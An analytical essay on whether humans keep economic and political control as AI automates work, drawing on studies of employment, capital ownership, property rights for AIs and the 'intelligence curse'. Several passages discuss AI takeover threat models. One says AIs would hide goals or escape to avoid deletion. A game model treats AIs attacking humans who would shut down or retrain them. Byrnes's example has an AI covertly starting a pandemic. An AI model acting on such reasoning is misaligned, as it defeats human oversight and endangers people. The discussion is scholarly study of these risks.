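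A Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring in Canada (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*). The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the technology is too new and firms still make only modest use of it. French firms expect a moderately negative effect over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais's survey of about 7,000 of them.

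AI can also change the work of people who keep their jobs, which hiring figures don't show. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) examines these changes using the MIT working group's interviews in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, the interviews took place between 2023 and 2025 and included executives, managers and employees. In some companies, customer service workers had begun to oversee a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers themselves. Such supervisory work can be skilled and well paid, as in a nuclear plant, or it can be tedious checking of the AI's output. Armstrong and Shah found that employers have considerable freedom to decide which kind they create.

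Two supervisors with the same job title and pay might also differ in leverage, with one having a lot and the other none. A walkout stops the work if the system can't run without the supervisor's judgment, but it changes nothing if the supervisor only approves results that the company would have used anyway.

The employment studies have a similar limitation. They measure how many people firms hire and keep, while workers' leverage depends on what a firm would lose if they stopped working. Measuring leverage would require evidence such as how much output firms lose during strikes, and whether strikers still win concessions as their employers adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues have proposed tracking AI's share of economic output and its part in major corporate decisions, but EconoTimes notes that they don't specify what level should prompt a response. If firms hire fewer young people, experienced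 workers could even gain leverage for a while, because fewer people would be trained to replace them.

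## Would owning capital keep humans in charge?

If machines take over most work, the income that used to go to workers will go to whoever owns the machines. People own them for now, so humans might keep their wealth, and the influence that comes with it, without working. Barnett compares this future to retirement. Retirees live comfortably on savings, investments and government benefits. Similarly, under laws that protect property, people in general could own land, businesses and shares and trade them with AIs for whatever they need.

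Retirees show that people can live well without wages, but most of them bought their assets with wages, which a generation that never earns any couldn't do. As Trammell and Patel point out, wealth now moves between generations mainly because people save from their pay and spend those savings in old age. Under full automation, a child's wealth would depend almost entirely on how much its parents own and how much of it they pass on. Workers who lose their savings can also earn more money, while a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing to fall back on.

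Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes a stronger argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If AIs earn no wages and own nothing, all income comes from capital and goes to humans. The owners don't need to be good investors, because AIs can invest for them, as venture capital firms do for their clients today. Davidson doesn't see why competition would push AIs into owning capital, since a person can let AIs run a business without supervision and still keep the profit. He thinks that even if AIs earned wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them little to save.

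A commenter objected that the argument about wages would also imply that competition stops any company from ever growing. In practice, some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and build a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to cost, but expected them to come close. He concluded that a few humans might end up with most of the wealth, but that humans as a whole would not lose it.

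### The fall of the landed aristocracy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that owning capital had already failed to keep one ruling class in power. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of Europe's capital and controlled its governments. Over the next one or two centuries, they lost their dominance to industrialists who had often started with very little, even though industry needed huge investments in factories, canals and railways, which should have favored people with capital. Humans who lived on the output of AIs would be in a similar position to those aristocrats.

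The aristocrats' decline was slower and gentler than this suggests, at least in Britain. In *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, Bond and Morton (2024) tracked the wealth of hereditary peers using probate records, which value people's estates at death. They found that this wealth began to fall only after the First World War, and they found no link to farmland prices. In an article for The Conversation, they put the peers' average wealth at over £20 million in today's money in the early 20th century and about £5 million later. So British aristocrats seem to have lost their economic dominance well before they lost much money, and they are still rich. Their share of national wealth shrank alongside that of other rich people, which suggests that owning land was only part of their problem.

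Millidge gives five reasons why owning capital didn't protect the aristocrats, and some apply to AI better than others.

First, the most valuable kind of capital changed. A landowner had to realize that factories were a better investment than fields, then sell or mortgage the fields to buy factories. Many people today have a similar problem, because their main asset is a home. Trammell and Patel note that real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and that an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. The land underneath wouldn't help much either, since the price of a median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a house's value comes from the building and being near other people, and both might matter less in an automated economy.

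Millidge's second reason is that index funds miss much of the growth in an economic revolution. These funds hold shares in every company on a list, but that growth happens in companies that aren't on it yet. Some of those companies need so little outside money that their founders keep most of the gains. Kulveit made the same point in reply to Davidson, and another commenter added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

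Ordinary investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed in November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for them (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), and index funds and retirement plans should give savers a stake over time (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). OpenAI is still private, though Kitson (*OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026) reports that it is preparing to list too. But people who buy shares at a listing have missed the growth that came before.

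The longer trend is also toward private ownership. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value and that firms don't want to describe in public. But Trammell told Patel in a 2026 interview that investing in the whole economy is already "not that hard", and guessed that it would get easier as AI made going public cheaper.

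But this doesn't explain how humans as a group would lose out. When ordinary savers miss the growth of a private company, the gains go to its founders and early investors, who are also human. As one of Davidson's defenders noted, rules that keep people out of private investments keep AIs out at least as firmly. So the difficulty of indexing is a good reason to expect inequality among humans. Humanity's share would shrink only if the new companies belonged to AIs or to nobody.

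Millidge's third reason is that landlords knew much less about factories than about farms, which let newcomers build up capital of their own. Harvests were fairly predictable, so landlords knew what a farm was worth to a tenant and could take nearly all of it as rent. For example, an industrialist who rented a field for £100 a year, as a farmer would, and used it to make £1,000 would keep £900 and could soon buy land of his own. Investors who can't tell what an AI could do with their money might leave it a similar surplus.

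The analogy is weakest here, because the duke who rented out the field didn't own the industrialist, whereas an AI's owner has a legal claim to whatever the AI earns. If each aristocrat had owned a staff of loyal engineers and managers as capable as any industrialist, the aristocracy might well have kept its share of the economy.

### How quickly a share can shrink

The fourth reason is that fast growth dilutes old fortunes. If incumbents lose even 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, that share eventually approaches zero. How soon this would matter depends on the size of the loss and the speed of growth.

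Let H be the wealth that humans hold at the start and A the wealth that AIs hold. If AI wealth grows g faster per year than human wealth, then after t years

human share = 1 / (1 + (A/H)e^(gt)).

AIs wouldn't have to be better investors for g to be positive. Suppose everyone earns 15% a year, humans spend a third of that, and AIs reinvest all of it. Human wealth then grows at 10% and AI wealth at 15%, so g is 5 percentage points. If humans start with 99% of all wealth, continuous growth gives the following result.

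| Years | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 89% | 148 times |
| 92 | 50% | about 9,800 times |
| 150 | 5% | 3.3 million times |

Humans lose their majority after 92 years, when they are about 9,800 times richer than at the start. They would be vastly disempowered relative to AIs, but they could still live in great comfort as long as AIs didn't bid up the price of land and energy beyond what humans could pay. Millidge also expects people to live much better during this period than they do now.

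If A stays at zero, the human share stays at 100% however fast the economy grows. So Millidge and Davidson disagree mainly about whether AIs, or other entities that no human steers, would come to hold any capital.

Even if AIs did gradually come to own most capital, the speed would matter. Suppose humans own everything at first, a fraction ℓ of the return on their capital goes to AIs each year, and the AIs reinvest everything and lose nothing. When total wealth has grown W-fold, the human share is W^(−ℓ). If ℓ is 50%, the human share falls to half when the economy has grown fourfold, which takes 14 years at 10% a year. If ℓ is 10%, the economy must grow about a thousandfold, which takes 69 years. If ℓ is 1%, it takes 693 years. Millidge is right that any permanent transfer to AIs shrinks the human share toward zero, but a small one hardly matters on the timescales people plan for. He thinks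 incumbents today keep less than half of the value of new growth, which would be a very large transfer, but most of what they lose now goes to other people.

AIs could start to accumulate capital if the law let them keep their earnings, as Barnett has proposed. They could also do so without such a law if they ran companies or funds that no person directed. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to family trusts and charitable foundations whose founders have committed them to spending slowly. In the United States, foundations must spend 5% of their assets each year, but that would hardly slow the growth of one that earned 30%. If an AI managed such a fund for centuries under a dead founder's instructions, the AI would own nothing, but there might be no living person who could decide how to use the money.

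### Which humans would own it

Davidson's argument is about humans as a group, but most people own very little. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and as of 2022, 42% held no stocks.

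Wages currently keep income much more equal than wealth. If nearly all income came from capital, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing from there, because rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns. Large university endowments, for example, have earned higher returns than small ones, since they can afford better managers and have more investments to choose from. The formula for humans and AIs also applies to two groups of people who start with equal wealth and earn 15% a year. If one group spends a third of its return and the other reinvests everything, the second group owns 99% of their combined wealth after 92 years.

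In the past, two processes worked against the concentration of wealth. As the rich accumulated machines, each additional machine earned less, and wages rose because the machines needed workers. New entrepreneurs also kept overtaking old fortunes. Full automation would end the first process. Trammell and Patel think it would also end the second, once the entrepreneurs are AIs that rich people own and leave to their children.

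Poor countries could also lose their main route to prosperity. They have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive. If labor no longer limited production, each country's income per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil and minerals wouldn't make up for this, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income. In the interview, Trammell suggested that developing countries start investing abroad now, through national funds or by helping citizens buy shares. Patel doubted that a country such as Nigeria owned much of Anthropic or the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix.

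Humans could therefore own all the world's capital while most people owned almost none. Davidson accepts this but considers it power concentration, a separate danger from everyone being disempowered. The distinction may not matter much to a family without shares. To remedy this, Trammell and Patel propose a steep international tax on capital, which requires governments that still answer to people who own no capital.

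### Owners who never stop saving

In an economy that runs on capital, Trammell and Patel expect the world to end up belonging to people who start out rich, save nearly everything and take the right amount of risk. The right amount comes from the Kelly rule, which maximizes the average growth rate of wealth. Suppose an investor has a 60% chance of doubling each stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Under the rule, the investor stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, and in the long run it grows by about 2% per bet. An investor who always stakes half loses over 3% per bet in the long run, even though the odds are favorable. Over a long enough period, investors who follow a rule close to this one end up with almost all the wealth.

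Patel raised a further possibility with Trammell and with Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind. AIs, or companies made up of them, might value growth for its own sake. Those that did would save more than the rest and come to own a growing share of the economy, so their preferences would increasingly determine what it produced. The argument requires only a few AIs to have this preference.

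Imas replied that people don't usually want wealth just to accumulate it. He said they want comfort and then admiration, which is why industrialists who have made their fortunes buy things and build libraries. He also expected rich people to spend more once capital became so plentiful that it earned little. But he accepted that Patel would be right about anyone who did want only to accumulate, and he had no answer to the point that a few such people might be enough.

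Trammell responded that such people already exist, but they haven't taken over the economy because when they die, their heirs squander the money or their foundations spend it. Patel added that before index funds existed, even careful heirs found it hard to keep up with the economy, because a few companies produced most of the growth. An AI doesn't die of old age or have children who might squander its fortune, and it could follow the same investment plan indefinitely.

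Doepke and Zilibotti (2008) explain the decline of the aristocracy in a similar way. In *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, they argue that parents teach the attitudes that are useful in their own line of work. Middle-class families, whose jobs rewarded skill and experience, raised patient and hard-working children. Landowners lived on rent and raised children with refined tastes in leisure. If living on capital had the same effect on humans today, they would spend more and more of their returns while AIs reinvested theirs. AI advisers could recommend saving more, but they couldn't make their owners want to save.

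This makes a persistent gap in growth rates more plausible without assuming that AIs would cheat anyone or invest better than humans. The gap still depends on AIs keeping what they earn. If a human owned the AI and really controlled it, the owner could order it to stop reinvesting and hand over the money.

### Owning without directing

Kulveit's reply to Davidson included an example of income that belongs to someone in name only. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, descends from bodies that have collected customs for the Crown since about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of control over these taxes and could spend the money. Today the authority collects far more in the king's name, but he has practically no say in any of it. AIs might similarly collect income in the name of humans who have little influence over how the AIs earn or use it.

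Other commenters objected that the kings didn't lose their power gradually and peacefully. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power with those examples in mind. That history looks more like a violent takeover followed by sensible surrenders than like gradual disempowerment. The objection is a good one about how kings lost control, but it doesn't affect Kulveit's other point, that a title can survive for centuries after its power has gone.

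Millidge's fifth reason is that companies already separate ownership from control. Managers know far more about the business and care more about it than shareholders who have invested in hundreds of companies. Shareholders can usually stop the worst abuses, but they rarely run the company. Millidge expects the gap between owners and managers to widen when the managers are AIs that think faster than the owners and work in industries the owners don't understand. Humans could then lose control of the economy long before they stopped owning most of the shares.

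Anthropic is a current example of investors owning capital without control, although both the investors and those in control are human. Its public investors own a claim on the profits of one of the world's most important AI companies but have almost no power over what it does. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to any profit. Seven of the founders control the company that holds this share. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the business, can elect most of the board. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how the special share votes, and that Anthropic warns public investors that they can't swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". Anthropic presents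 this structure as a way to protect its public mission, and investors knew about it when they bought.

Shareholders without control can still sell their shares for money to spend, but the sale may change nothing at the company, because the shares give the buyer no control either. A controlling shareholder has much more power. Patel noted that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay out its profits instead of building data centers with them. For ownership to keep humans in charge, enough of them would need that kind of power and would need to understand their companies well enough to use it.

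Davidson thinks human owners could stay in charge, because they would have capable AIs on their side too. An investor whose AI honestly explained what the managers were doing would be much better informed than shareholders are today. This is a reasonable answer to Millidge's worry about knowledge, as long as the AI serves the investor. It is less help to someone with a few shares in an index fund, who might understand what a company was doing and still have no way to stop it.

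## Would laws and property rights protect humans from stronger AIs?

Owning land or shares protects people only while others respect their ownership. The economic-agent picture therefore depends on AIs continuing to obey property law after they become much stronger than humans. Most arguments for legal protection are about violence and theft, but the gradual disempowerment critique is mainly about control. Law might stop AIs from killing or robbing people without keeping people in charge, much as a foreign resident can live safely in a country without being able to vote there.

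### Why stronger parties might obey the law

Barnett points out that every person is already far weaker than the rest of society and could do little if everyone else decided to kill them and take their belongings. Few people live in fear of this, because society maintains laws, courts and police that protect individuals. Barnett thinks similar institutions could protect humans when AIs are collectively stronger.

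Weak people don't necessarily become victims, because society protects individuals. But it does so partly because each of its members wants the same protection. If AIs held most of the power, they would need their own reason to protect humans.

Erdil argues that AIs would lose more than they gained by robbing humans. Suppose the economy produces 100 units of income and AIs receive 99. Taking the last unit would increase their income by about 1%, but if the theft made contracts less trustworthy and cut output by 2%, they would end up with 98. This argument holds only if theft from humans disrupts trade among AIs. If AIs could rob humans and still trust one another, even a small gain might be worth taking.

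In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu argued that a difference in values is not enough to start a war, and that a negotiated settlement is more likely. War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is usually a division that both would prefer to war. Salib and Goldstein give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* in which humans and AIs have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

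Peace could be very likely and still leave humans with a small share of the world's resources and no say over the rest. By the same arithmetic, if humans had only a 5% chance of winning a war, they could expect 4% of the resources from fighting and the AIs could expect 76%. Any peaceful split that gave humans between 4% and 24% would then be better for both sides than war.

### Giving AIs something to lose

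The first AIs that can plan and act independently will probably be too weak to take over. Their owners will be able to modify or delete them, so any that have their own goals will have reason to hide those goals or try to escape. Barnett proposes letting such AIs own themselves, make contracts and hold property if they ask for it. For example, an AI of roughly human ability that wanted as many paperclips as possible could then openly buy or make them. It would have reason not to steal them, because it could be deactivated and get no more.

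Barnett accepts that these freedoms wouldn't restrain an AI that valued theft for its own sake, and he would combine them with some technical controls. If aligning AIs to humans turns out to be easy, he thinks people would lose little by granting the freedoms, because aligned AIs could give their earnings to the people they serve.

Salib and Goldstein model a similar proposal as a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". The AIs are about as capable as people, can plan strategically and have some goals that their owners don't share. Under current law they are property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI would want to prevent this.

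Each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as a human attack. The payoffs are as follows, with the humans' payoff first.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Whatever the AIs do, humans do better by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't. The AIs face the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each side 3,000.

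Threats of punishment wouldn't help, because the AIs already expect deletion. A promise not to delete them might help if the resulting arrangement produces enough for both sides. Suppose humans keep AIs alive and make them work for human purposes. The AIs will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they could expect from fighting, and humans will keep to the arrangement only if they get more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving AIs alone. Both conditions can be met only if the total exceeds 4,000. AIs would also doubt the promise, since humans would have to give something up to keep it and could withdraw it later.

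Salib and Goldstein argue that the right to make contracts works better because trade makes both sides richer. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Property rights would let it keep that payment. Tort rights would let it sue for compensation if someone damaged it, so a human couldn't simply threaten to delete it instead of paying.

A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, and each deal leaves both sides able to trade again. In the model, each side gains 3 from a deal, so after 1,667 deals each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

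That total counts a deal in the distant future as fully as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but enough discounting defeats the argument altogether. If d is the fraction by which each deal is worth less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/d. Trade beats a surprise attack only if

3/d > 5,000,

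so d must be below 0.06%. At 0.1%, trading forever is worth only 3,000. The payoffs are illustrative, so the threshold is too, but peace requires patient players and gains from trade that are large compared with what an attacker could seize.

Even then, an AI that expects humans to attack does best by attacking first. Legal rights could help by signaling that humans intend to trade, but they only make peace possible and don't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any general right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, because each of these rights could upset the balance.

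Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade. In an experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, which made them more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the two sides had lasting reasons to do business with each other.

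Comparative advantage might keep human work valuable to AIs, depending partly on what the AIs are short of. If they are short of computer chips, they might pay people to maintain their servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If they are short of energy, feeding and housing a worker uses up what they need most, and they could gain by seizing the power supply. The model also requires that neither side can foresee a last deal. If both knew when human work would become useless, they would have reason to attack before then. So in the model, humans have the most protection during the transition and the least under full automation, which is the situation the critics worry about.

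AIs might also use their earnings to become strong enough to win a war with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein answer that without rights for AIs, war would probably come immediately, so granting rights would at worst delay it. They accept that humans would have no hope of winning the later war, and suggest making the rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued against Barnett's proposal on the grounds that an AI with property rights might still gain from crimes it could hide. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by starting a pandemic that killed the people mismanaging their part of a contract, with a 40% chance of getting caught. It might take the risk, since AIs don't get sick. It couldn't openly negotiate for the same gain, because the offer would be extortion. Byrnes thinks that people rarely look for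 such plans because they care about fitting in, and that AIs may not care about this.

Barnett maintains that most possible goals are easier to pursue through lawful trade. That may be true, but Byrnes's argument requires only a few exceptions. How well the law deterred AIs with those exceptional goals would depend on how often investigators caught AIs that were trying to avoid detection.

### Fear of being next

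In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 podcast interview, Assadi argues that AIs with lasting goals should be free to refuse work, earn wages and own anything a person can own. His argument doesn't require human labor to have any value, because humans could live entirely on income from land and companies. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, so he shares its founders' commercial interest in automation.

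Assadi's main example is Alaska, where all property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the US Constitution and divide Alaska's property among themselves. They don't, because each would then wonder whether it was next, and people who expect to lose their property have little reason to work or invest. He also points to Russia after the 1917 revolution, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80%, though the civil war caused some of that decline.

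AIs might have the same fear, since each generation would expect a better one to make it obsolete. An AI with savings would then have good reason to oppose a rule that lets others rob owners who no longer do useful work. Even AIs that expected to remain the strongest might depend on weaker ones, which could refuse to work if they felt threatened.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that an AI might never expect to become useless if engineers could keep upgrading it. Assadi replied that people might become upgradable too. Filan also suggested that the strongest AIs could seize weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves on them, an advantage that Alaska's conquerors wouldn't have. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first, but agreed that it was an open question whether this would work.

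Respect for property might also collapse after a single violation. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of trying to take human property. If 200 such AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would try is 63%. Assadi found the possibility of a chain reaction "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another.

Assadi's argument gives AIs a selfish reason to protect owners weaker than themselves, which Barnett's does not. The reason holds only if there are many AIs with different interests. Assadi accepts that property rights would do little against a single AI that suddenly became able to do everything alone. He puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% under his proposal, and perhaps twice that without it.

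These guesses are about violence. On control, Assadi expects AIs to own most property in the end "kind of regardless of what we do", because they will earn more than people and invest the money. In the AXRP interview, Assadi therefore defends human safety while largely accepting that humans will lose their economic dominance.

### Chimpanzees and conquered peoples

One critic asked Barnett whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. Assadi answers this kind of question by arguing that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Amazon doesn't take ice cream from a man selling it on a beach, even though he probably doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software.

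Humans have an advantage over chimpanzees because they understand contracts and will already have a working legal system when strong AIs arrive. But the ice cream seller is also protected because Amazon doesn't control the police, so the example gives little guidance about a future in which the stronger party also enforces the law.

Filan used eating pigs as a test case for whether fear of being next changes behavior. Someone who expects AIs to become stronger than people has reason to discourage the strong from killing the weak, yet most people who work on AI risk eat meat. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect others' lives in return, and that most people have never thought about setting an example for AIs. He argued that AIs would know that stronger AIs were coming.

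Patel's examples of the East India Company and the conquistadors don't involve the problem of communication, since the conquered peoples could trade. Assadi replies that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land. The royal family of Hyderabad kept its lands and titles until 1948, after the British had left.

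These cases are good evidence that conquest need not mean extermination or total theft, and that people can lose control while keeping their property. Hyderabad's rulers, for example, stayed rich while Britain governed India. Assadi explains that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made Mexico easier to run. AIs would not have this reason to keep human leaders if those leaders were no help in governing.

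The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson encouraged them to adopt modern farming so that they would need less land, and they set up a government similar to the United States'. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson abandoned the earlier agreements. Assadi calls this irrational, because it taught other tribes that they couldn't trust the United States. That may be correct, but the Cherokees still lost their land. A stronger party's long-term interest in keeping its word is weak protection if those in power want something else more.

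British colonization destroyed most of Tasmania's Aboriginal population. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system. He thinks AIs would be different because they would start out under human property law, long before the gap in ability became so wide.

### Who enforces the law, and who changes it

Kulveit observes that a property right often amounts to a row in a database that a state or company runs. It protects the owner only if someone has the power, the information and the will to enforce it, and totalitarian and colonial governments have often lacked the will. The assumption that human property will remain secure is therefore also an assumption about who will hold power.

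Salib and Goldstein consider a similar objection, that law reflects the balance of power but can't change it. They answer that law coordinates millions of people who would otherwise act separately. A judge won't enforce an AI's contract without a law that recognizes it, and an AI company won't give an outdated model its own bank account unless the law requires it. This answer is convincing as long as people run the courts, companies and police. If AIs did that work, the safety of human property would depend on whether they followed the law and on the goals of the state they worked for.

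Those with enough influence can also change the law without breaking it. For example, AI-run companies that need land for power stations could persuade the legislature to let them buy homes at the market price without the owners' consent. The companies would pay every homeowner in full, but the owners could no longer refuse to sell.

Salib and Goldstein don't take a firm position on whether AIs should vote, but they argue that AIs could be secure without votes. They point out that noncitizens and foreign corporations can have secure contracts and property in the United States with few or no political rights, since taxing them too heavily would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. But humans could end up in the same position, with enforceable contracts and valuable property in a society whose laws they no longer influence. Humans would also be less secure than today's foreign investors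 if AIs had nothing to gain from dealing with them.

### Counting AIs

Before a court can protect or punish an AI, it has to know which AI it is dealing with. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of the AIs has been using a defense contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, none of the others accepts responsibility, and it isn't clear whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen.

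Ownership raises the same problem. If an AI with $1 million makes 1,000 copies of itself, the law must decide whether the original owns the money or all of them share it. A fine deters an AI only if it is paid by the AI that misbehaved or by others with the same goals. How AIs are counted also matters to Assadi's argument, because a million copies that have the same goals and coordinate perfectly would have no reason to fear one another.

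Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Every official action would need a secure digital certificate, so investigators could trace it to the company and its human owners. The managing AIs would need the company's money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with AIs they trusted. Companies whose AIs chose badly would waste their resources and fail. The surviving companies would act consistently enough for fines and lawsuits to influence them, even though the AIs running them kept copying themselves and merging.

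One objection to the proposal is that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth and speed up gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues respond by asking "Compared to what?", since under present law the profits from automation may well go to the few companies that build and own AI. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to displaced workers or to everyone. Such taxes might also do less economic harm than taxes on wages, since AIs may not prefer leisure to work.

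They propose addressing the loss of political control through politics. People would still vote, and their governments could ban AIs from critical sectors, let A-corps grow only if they proved trustworthy, or require varied training so that AIs didn't all share the same goals.

This is a reasonable answer to the worry about inequality, but a much weaker answer to the worry about control. Under the proposal, AIs would make the decisions inside the companies, so people would have to restrain them from outside through taxes and regulation. That would work only if governments still did what voters wanted once A-corps rather than workers paid most of the taxes.

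## Would governments still answer to citizens whose work they do not need?

People can restrain AI-run companies through taxes and regulation only if their governments respond to them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue that governments look after people largely because they need them, and that AI could end this need. States now depend on their citizens to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and officials, and not to strike or revolt.

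### What states need from people

Taxes on work bring governments more money than any other source, as Irwin, Wu and Barez note in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital gets 40% of income, but only 1% when capital gets 99%. The government could tax AI companies instead, but then it would no longer recover the cost of a school by taxing the higher wages of its former pupils.

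States also need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* describes a common theory that links the rise of democracies to military technology. Drago and Laine give an ancient example from research by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

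A government with a robot army would need the cooperation of very few people. But software could also enforce rules about who may give which orders, and Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier or harder overall. AIs could also replace the officials who assess taxes and decide benefit claims, and who might now object to an unlawful instruction.

Third, governments need their citizens to put up with them. A general strike would do little harm to a fully automated economy, so citizens' remaining leverage would be the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to help states detect nearly all serious threats, and think cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless.

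A government need not stop relying on its citizens for taxes and for policing at the same time. It might get most of its money from AI companies but still rely on human police officers, who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Its citizens would then have lost their leverage as taxpayers but kept some of their ability to resist.

### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state lives on income from resources such as oil, so it depends little on taxing its citizens' work. Many such states have neglected their people. Economists use the term "resource curse" for the broader tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly. Drago and Laine's "intelligence curse" is the same problem with AI as the resource. Governments and companies that earn their money from AI would lose their incentive to invest in people.

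Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil eventually runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, but AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run the wells, staff the ministries and serve in the army. Oil states are therefore limited evidence about AI, because their governments can do without taxes on work but not without workers.

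Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker than it looks. The country has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and in the passage they quote, the World Bank blames war, political upheaval and authoritarian rule. The comparison needs evidence from many countries, including some without oil.

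### Does oil hold back democracy?

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found no sign that resource wealth makes countries more authoritarian. They thought earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries, so they followed each country over time, using records that went back as far as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, democracy tended to be weaker when resource income was higher in eight and stronger in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. A statistical model of 163 countries between 1800 and 2006 also associated higher oil income with more democracy.

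Andersen and Ross (2014) reached a different conclusion about recent decades from the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They pointed out that following only resource-rich countries can't show what would have happened to them without the resources. A drug that slowed recovery would look harmless if most patients who took it eventually got better and nobody compared their recovery times with those of patients who didn't take it. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without much oil democratized far more.

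The long historical record also combined two very different periods. Before the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. According to one study that Andersen and Ross cite, these changes raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

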